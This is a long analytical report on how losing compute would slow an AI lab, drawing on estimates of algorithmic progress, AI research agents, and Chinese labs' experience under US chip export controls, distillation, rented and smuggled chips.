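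After an attack on an AI program, outsiders can test the models the lab releases and compare them with its earlier ones, whereas a bomb program produces nothing public until a weapon test. This helps them estimate the delay only while the lab keeps releasing its best models. A government that has lost data centers may prefer to keep those models secret, as Iran now does with its nuclear sites.

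## How far algorithmic progress continues when compute is short

A lab that loses chips keeps the methods it has found, and its researchers can keep looking for better ones. How much this makes up for the missing chips depends on how fast AI methods improve and how much compute that improvement uses. Researchers have measured the pace several times, with results that differ by more than a factor of ten, and they know less about how much compute the improvement uses.

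### Measuring progress at a fixed level of capability

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same level of capability in different years. If a model at that level took 10^26 operations to train last year and a new one takes a quarter as many, algorithms have become four times as efficient.

Few tests stay useful long enough to compare old and new models directly, because old models fail every question and new ones answer nearly all of them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) described a way around this problem. Performance rises with compute in a regular pattern, so an analyst can calculate how much developers would have had to scale up an old model to match a new one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance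 fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate. They worked in four steps:

1. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.
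2. They measured what compute buys by itself. Meta trained the models within each of three Llama families in the same way but at different sizes. Across the families, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average.
3. They subtracted the effect of compute from the gains of frontier models, which left about 0.3 units a year for better algorithms.
4. They converted the remainder back into compute. A lab that wanted 0.3 units from compute alone would need about six times as much, so algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

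Step 2 is the weak step because it relies on twelve models from one company. The three Llama families give rates of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The central estimate rises to 9 times a year if Ho and colleagues track the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

By these figures, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the yearly gain (0.3 of 0.55 units). If a lab's compute stopped growing but its algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the lab would take about 22 months to make the progress that used to take 12.

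Other estimates also attribute most AI progress to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It combined compute estimates with capability scores for models from 2023 to 2025, then drew a line through the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. On that line, the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A commenter objected that a few models drive the result, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3,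 because their developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, and almost any later model would look efficient next to them.

I think the objection is right about what the number means, and it matters here.

The high rate describes how little compute a follower needs to reach a capability level that another developer first reached inefficiently. A leading program that has suffered damage has to reach new levels, so the sixfold or ninefold estimate suits it better.

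Even these estimates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, which a lab keeps after losing chips as long as it has copies.

### Methods already found and methods still to find

Physical damage does not undo algorithmic discoveries, so a lab that lost its best model along with its chips could train a replacement with less compute than the original took. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train a year ago would take about 1.7 × 10^25 today, which would run in less than a week on 100,000 H100 chips.

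Damage can slow later algorithmic discoveries. The table shows how long a lab with no new chips would need to regain its pre-damage effective compute through better algorithms if discovery continued at full speed.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | After losing half its chips | After losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (bottom of Ho and colleagues' range) | Never | Never |
| 6× (central estimate) | 5 months | 15 months |
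| 9× (best algorithms at each date) | 4 months | 13 months |
| 50× (top of the range) | 2 months | 7 months |

These are only the times needed to regain the old level, and an undamaged lab would have made further progress in the meantime. They also grow in proportion to any slowdown in research. If losing 90% of its compute slowed the lab's research by a factor of three, the 15 months would become almost four years. So the estimate depends heavily on how much of the sixfold gain came from experiments that the lab no longer has the compute to run.

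### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, it adds up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

Many of the 36 algorithmic advances took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now perform in under two days. Nine of the advances needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them took a lot of hardware for a short time.

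Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the compute needed to develop innovations is rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or 1,000 H100s running for about 38 days. A lab reduced from a million H100s to 100,000 could run about 950 projects of that size a year. If one in twenty succeeded, the lab would still make 47 innovations a year, more than the total on Barnett's list.

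That calculation overstates what the damaged lab could do, for several reasons. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the count omits failures, early trials, and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a very large run. The list also leaves out innovations that the leading closed labs kept secret, and everything that happens after pretraining. Barnett also did not measure how much each innovation helped, so half of the innovations can't be treated as half of the progress.

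However, the compute researchers used overstates what they needed, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economize. Similarly, the 2.5-fold yearly growth may have occurred because ideas need bigger experiments than they used to, or because researchers run bigger experiments when they have more chips.

### Methods that only pay off in large runs

A method can take little compute to discover and still need a large training run to be of much use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) separates improvements that help equally at every scale from those that help more as runs get larger. It attributes only a minor share of the total efficiency gain to the first kind. According to the paper, the rest requires labs to keep adding compute and has favored developers with the most chips.

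This affects what a damaged lab keeps. In the usual formula, effective compute is compute times algorithmic efficiency, so losing 90% of the chips cuts the effective compute of the next training run to a tenth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them:

capability = training compute × the smaller of (algorithmic efficiency, training compute)

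Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute and an algorithmic efficiency of 50, then loses 90% of its compute. The usual formula multiplies the two, so the lab's effective compute falls from 5,000 to 500. In the extreme version, 10 units of compute let the lab use only 10 of its 50 units of efficiency, so its effective compute falls to 100. The drop is then fiftyfold instead of tenfold, and better algorithms wouldn't help until the lab had more chips.

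Real AI development presumably falls somewhere between the two formulas, but the evidence on where is thin and conflicting. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested a version of its model in which algorithms could change how steeply performance rises with scale, and found the effect negligible. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether progress differs by scale but did not have enough data.

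Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, the pattern they found could be a result of abundant chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A lab that expected its runs to stay small would look for different methods.

### Researchers that run on the same chips

A loss of chips also removes researchers where the researchers are AI agents, and agents now do a growing share of the work.

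Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation. No task reached full autonomy. Because Anthropic's own model did the grading, the trend is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

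OpenAI instead measured how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, compared with 13%. That month, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

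All this work uses compute. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400 (OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

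AI-driven research still used a modest share of Anthropic's research compute, which the company estimated at about 12% for one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

A hypothetical lab shows why that share matters. It uses 12 units of research compute to run agents and 88 for experiments, and its agents do 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. Suppose a day of agent work is worth as much as a day of human work, and that research speed follows the formula Tadepalli borrows from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. That formula gives labor slightly more weight than compute. The table shows how many times slower algorithmic research becomes on the day of the loss.

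| Research compute lost | Lab with only human researchers | Agents and experiments cut equally | All agents kept, experiments cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 5.3 | Not possible |

After a moderate loss of compute, the lab can keep its agents running and cut back on experiments, which leaves it not much worse off than a lab staffed by people. After a 90% loss, it has 10 units left, fewer than the agents alone were using. The more a lab depends on agents, the smaller the loss that leaves it unable to run them all.

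Counting an agent day as equal to a human day overstates what agents add, so the 1.8 and the 5.3 are probably too high. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments still need compute. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times faster but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

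These figures give an upper limit on how much losing its AI agents would slow a lab. If AI assistance speeds up the lab's progress by 20%, losing every agent removes at most that 20% gain, in addition to the slowdown from lost experiments. If assistance has nearly doubled the pace, as METR's central estimate suggests, losing the agents could reduce the current pace by nearly half.

### Does scarcity force efficiency or starve research?

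Some analysts expect a lab short of chips to become more inventive. Barnett argues that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner, and turn to innovations that take fewer resources to develop and are more useful for small systems. If developers favored large-scale methods only because chips were plentiful, a shortage would also push them toward methods that are rare in Gundlach and colleagues' history.

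Even a lab with a million chips benefits from a method that halves the compute needed for training, and it is already looking for one. Scarcity can make a lab waste less compute and change where it looks for savings, but it doesn't create the motive to look. So the savings should make up for part of the lost compute, but there is no obvious reason why they would make up for all of it.

The opposing view is that efficiency gains come from experiments, which a lab without chips can't run. Tadepalli says that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that labs with much less compute than the leaders find it harder to run experiments. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attaches the condition "given enough compute" to the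 prospect of AI developing its own successor.

OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 provide a small piece of evidence. On August 7 the company limited work on Astra, its most capable class of model, to more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips that staff assigned to Astra for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Other models' allocation rose by 17%, absorbing about 85% of the chips Astra gave up. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%.

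Researchers had other work ready for the chips within days, which suggests that OpenAI had a queue of experiments waiting for compute. This favors the starvation view, because a lab with such a queue loses real work when it loses chips. But the numbers record where the chips went and don't measure how valuable the substitute experiments were. If researchers were filling idle machines with low-value work, losing those machines would do little to slow progress.

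Labs already hold much of the evidence that could show how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often a method that does best in a small experiment still does best in a run a hundred times larger. If it usually does, a lab with few chips can keep finding improvements for large models. Data on how much compute goes into failed experiments would also help, and Barnett proposes interviewing researchers to find out. Outsiders could track the best model that anyone can train with a small, fixed amount of compute, such as 10^24 operations. If that model improves as fast as frontier models do after accounting for their growth in compute, progress doesn't depend much on scale. If it improves much more slowly, Gundlach and colleagues are right that scale matters, and a damaged lab would lose more progress than the share of chips it lost suggests.

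A direct test would need a lab that suddenly lost most of its compute and published what happened to its research. The closest available evidence comes from labs that have been short of chips for years, such as those in China, but they can copy methods from labs ahead of them, which a damaged leader could not do.

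## What chip export controls show about rivals short of compute

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese labs have kept building models. These restrictions are the closest thing to a natural experiment in denying compute to a serious AI program. China has between a tenth and a seventh of the world's AI compute, but in April 2026 its best models were only about seven months behind American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Chinese labs have ways to make up for missing chips, but most of these would not help a leading AI program recover from physical damage.

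### How large the shortfall is

The strike simulation's figure of about 14% for China's share of compute comes partly from ChinaTalk's count, which adds four sources to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million sold worldwide.

| Source of China's compute | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips rented in data centers abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
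| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

ChinaTalk's companion article on demand also reached 2.8 million, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the total depends heavily on the assumed share of chips in use. The article estimates that China's known workloads need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

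According to a customs-based analysis by Epoch AI, which 蕃新聞 reported in October, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The United States accounts for 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and 78% of that acquired in the first half of 2026. Customs records wouldn't show chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may partly explain why ChinaTalk's figure for China is higher, at 14%. On these figures, the United States has roughly five to seven times as much compute as China.

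Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Forecasts of the compute ratio depend mostly on policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study projecting that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its export controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, and less than 4 times as much if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Nvidia chip. Anthropic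 competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so its choice of study deserves some caution. But 11 to 1 is a reasonable figure for a China without rented or smuggled chips. Removing those from ChinaTalk's count leaves China with about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, against roughly 15 million for the United States.

### How many months a shortfall should cost

The expected lag of a country with a fifth of the leader's compute depends on where it gets its methods. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lab's algorithms improve only as fast as its own compute allows, and each halving of compute adds about seven months to its lag. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be about 16 months behind.

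Now suppose that the follower has methods as good as the leader's. Its shortfall in effective compute is then only its shortfall in chips. If the leader's compute doubles every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year) and its methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, its effective compute grows about 20-fold a year. A fivefold shortfall is a little over six months of growth at that rate:

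months behind = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(20)

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if the follower has the leader's methods | Lag if the follower must find its own |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 6 months | 16 months |
| 7 to 1 | 8 months | 20 months |
| 11 to 1 | 10 months | 24 months |

The reported lag of about seven months fits the middle column. These numbers are rough because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but they suggest that Chinese labs are short of chips without being far behind in methods, and that access to good methods matters more than the extra chips. A follower that loses its rented and smuggled chips moves from the top row to the bottom one, which adds four months to its lag if it keeps the leader's methods, while losing the methods adds ten months or more in any row.

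### Better methods at home

Some of the good methods come from Chinese labs. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, has a new design that can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once with a fraction of the compute its predecessor needed. Chris McGuire, a critic of Chinese labs at the Council on Foreign Relations, concedes that the model contains real engineering achievements and that Chinese labs are largely keeping pace with American ones in algorithmic efficiency.

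DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing lab Moonshot AI released in July, rivals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks and in some tests matched or beat it with far less compute. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that American chip curbs had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". Z.AI, another Chinese lab, is under the same pressure. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (weights), and it says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

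Anthropic replies that these improvements have not made up for the missing compute. Both views can be true, because a lab that matches the leader's methods still has fewer chips, which is why Chinese models trail. DeepSeek also said it didn't have enough chips to offer the stronger version of V4 to most customers.

### Distillation

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model many questions, often hard ones in coding or mathematics. It records the answers, including any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers everywhere use distillation to some extent, such as to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

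Distillation saves compute because finding a good answer takes much more compute than copying one. Leading labs teach models to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning, which involves many failed attempts. If a problem takes 50 attempts, the leader has to run all 50, while the follower trains on the one that succeeded. The follower also skips some of the experiments the leader needed to find out which problems were worth using.

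In 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access rules and collect its models' outputs, and that OpenAI and Google have condemned the same practice. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the American labs allege more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million interactions with Claude. He attributes all of them to DeepSeek, though the totals may cover several Chinese labs. That July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经.

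Beijing calls the accusations baseless and the American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", DW reports. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered Kratsios the next day, crediting China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. In the reply 财经 quotes, he objected to politicizing technology and trade but did not address distillation. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, also thinks the accusations explain less than Washington suggests. She told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

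The counts of accounts and interactions show how much text the labs collected, not how much that text improved their models. If each of the 16 million interactions produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, while pretraining a large model uses trillions. Distillation can't replace pretraining, so a follower still needs a strong model of its own to start from. Distillation could help a great deal in the later stages of training, where a small amount of very good data can improve a model a lot. Anthropic itself thinks labs need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively.

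A delay at Z.AI after distillation became harder is better evidence than the interaction counts, which show only an opportunity. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, which would make the delay a month or two, only partly due to the safeguards. This is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

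### Rented chips abroad

Until November 2026, American export law restricted where chips could be shipped, but mostly not who could use them over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest models on chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years.

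Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly all the world's capacity that might be for rent after the leading American labs have taken their share. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million.

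Data center staff told 财经 that many Chinese companies train models abroad and serve customers at home, since training needs the best chips, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. These reports conflict with ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, given the delays in sending data over long distances. If training abroad is common, rented chips make up a larger share of Chinese research compute than of China's total compute.

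Washington closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the main terms:

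- Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, at one site or across several linked ones.
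- Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the buyer is American.

The threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data center (Garcia Herrero, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026). Nvidia soon told its Southeast Asian partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026).

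Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. That is a slowdown factor of at least two, and one of the few such estimates to come from inside a lab. With the illustrative parameters from the section on growth models, the formula gives a slowdown factor of two when a lab loses about 60% of its research compute. Rented chips are only a little over a third of China's total, but a 60% loss is plausible for a lab that does most of its training abroad, so the forecast and the formula roughly agree.

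If the interval doubles and stays doubled, Moonshot's next three major models will arrive six, 12 and 18 months late. Release dates are an imprecise measure of delay, though, because a lab can launch a smaller model sooner, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.4 while its larger model waited. According to the same report, the new rule could push that larger model into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

### Smuggled chips

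Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about as much compute as xAI had at the time, and roughly a third of China's total, excluding rented chips.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. One started from indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and scaled this up by assuming that authorities and reporters had detected about a quarter of the trade. The other started from the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and how much they sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The detection rate matters most and is largely a guess, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

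Smuggling also seems to have increased in response to the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggling over the next three months or so. Buyers will probably replace part of any compute they lose to a new rule by other routes, at a higher price. This is easier for a country buying a few percent of the world's chips than it would be for one trying to replace most of its own.

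Smuggled chips can also be hard to use in large numbers, because Nvidia would not service them. But American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 doesn't name the chips, although its report on the previous version did.

### Stolen weights

The 2026 accusations concern chips and model outputs, but a follower could also try to steal a leading model's weights. A successful thief gains a one-time jump to the level of the stolen model without paying the training cost. It can also use the model without the owner's limits or monitoring and generate as much training data from it as its chips allow.

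Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief the compute to run it widely. If DeepSeek could not serve its own V4 to most customers, it could not have served them a stolen model of the same size either. A shortage of compute also limits how much the model can help the thief's research, since every copy working as a research agent needs chips. The weights don't include most of what the owner would use to build the next model, such as the training code, the data and the records of failed experiments.

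Suppose a follower is 12 months behind, progresses at half the leader's pace, and steals the leader's latest model. Its lag falls to zero that day. A year later the leader has made 12 months of progress and the follower only six, so the follower is six months behind. After two years it is 12 months behind again. It would fall behind more slowly if it used the stolen model to speed up its research, and would hardly fall behind if it stole every new model.

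The rule that restricted rented chips also removed a special export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### Why a damaged leader would lose more

In the table of lags, a follower with a lasting fivefold compute shortfall is about six months behind if it can copy the leader's methods. A leader with the same shortfall would fall 16 months behind its own baseline, because it would have to find new methods itself with a fifth of the compute and would have no stronger model to distill.

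The delay is shorter at first, as in the section on growth models. If only one of several frontier labs were damaged, that lab could learn from the others through their products, published research and former employees, much as Chinese labs do now. A damaged leader could also start copying any rival that overtook it. The 16-month estimate therefore fits best when damage hits most frontier labs at once.

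Damage to a leader also delays the followers that copy it. Suppose a leader was due to reach a milestone in month 12 and a follower in month 19. If the leader loses half its research compute and slows by a factor of 1.7, it arrives in month 20. A follower that depended entirely on copying would then arrive in about month 27, eight months late, even though its own chips were undamaged. A follower that did more of its own research would be delayed less. Export controls on a follower don't delay the leader in this way, so the Chinese case gives no direct evidence about this effect.

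Anthropic and McGuire both favor shutting off the workarounds, and both expect the lag to grow a lot if Washington does so. Anthropic predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months and McGuire one "measured in years". The table gives 10 to 24 months for an 11-to-1 advantage, so Anthropic's range is possible, but its upper end requires Chinese labs to lose nearly all access to American methods. Tighter chip rules and better safeguards wouldn't stop those labs from reading papers or having good ideas of their own.

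### What else holds Chinese labs back

Chinese labs have fewer chips than American labs both because of export controls and because they have less money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Brookings names limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese labs, especially startups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Amazon plans $220 billion in capital spending for 2026 alone. Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips even without the controls, so attributing the whole shortfall to the controls overstates their effect.

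China has also restricted its own chip supply. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing limited imports of the chip. DeepSeek optimized V4 to run on Huawei chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction.

The strength of the controls has also changed repeatedly. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections, which were nearly as good for many purposes, until Washington banned those in October 2023. Nvidia followed with the H20. In January 2026, BIS (2026) said it would consider licenses for the H200, a much more powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming denial. Because the controls kept changing and some Chinese buyers got chips by other routes, it is hard to tell how much the controls slowed China's AI developers.

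Comparing labs may also be more useful than comparing countries, because labs build the models. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites one estimate that the whole Chinese AI industry has about as much compute as OpenAI. A Chinese lab with a fifth of ChinaTalk's national total would have 560,000 H100-equivalents, a third of OpenAI's compute. If the lab had the leader's methods, the formula would predict a lag of about four months, or about seven months with a tenth of the national total. A better estimate of how much compute the best Chinese labs control would therefore help more than a better national estimate.

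Chinese labs were behind before the controls began, and DW describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind. Neither the narrowing gap nor the remaining lag shows whether the controls worked, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited chips.

### A slow squeeze compared with a sudden loss

Chinese labs have had four years to adapt. They have designed models for the chips they could get, learned to use Huawei's hardware, and found suppliers abroad. When they expected tighter rules in November 2026, they tried to rent more foreign capacity beforehand, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). By contrast, a lab that lost chips overnight would have plans, code and half-finished training runs designed for plenty of compute, so for a while it would waste some of the compute it had left.

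Export controls also mostly reduce later chip deliveries, leaving installed chips in place. In the chips-only calculation in the section on simulations, losing 90% of all later additions delayed a milestone 36 months away by 25 months, while a one-time loss of 90% of installed compute delayed it by two months. China's experience resembles the first case. An analyst who used it to predict the effect of a one-time loss, with chip factories still delivering, could overestimate the delay to distant milestones and would underestimate the delay to a milestone a few months away.

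Compute that export controls deny to one side may go to the other, whereas destroyed chips are unavailable to both. The Business Times reports, for example, that Asian data centers have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand.

The November rule comes closer to a sudden loss than any earlier export control, because it threatens capacity that Chinese labs already use. If BIS refuses licenses when the 90 days run out in February 2027, those labs could lose more than a third of China's compute within months. The release dates and test scores of their models over the following year would be the best evidence of how much a large, fast loss slows a lab. Chinese labs could still learn from American models, so the same loss would probably delay a leading lab longer.

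## Absolute months or a change in the lead

If the November rule cuts Chinese labs off from rented chips in February 2027, outsiders won't know the absolute delay, because they won't know when the labs' next models would otherwise have arrived. They can still compare the new models with American ones to work out whether China has fallen further behind. This change in the lead can differ a lot from the absolute delay. A government that needs time to prepare for advanced AI cares about the delay, while one that fears domination by a rival cares about the lead.

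### How analysts measure a lead

Epoch AI measures China's lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The lag on a given day is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model so far. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

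A later Epoch AI analysis compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly substitutes for comparing countries because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed by four months on average. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag for Chinese open models.

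The US government's estimate of the lag is longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's statistical method treats models like students taking an exam, and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together.

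Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported a 2.7% gap on one leaderboard and called the gap effectively closed.

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 looks about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, and eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest in CAISI's set. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

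Tests that nearly every good model passes can't show which models are best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write more broadly in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era", so comparing models over several years on a single fixed set is misleading. Developers can also train toward public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason, and warns that its own estimate may understate the gap between them.

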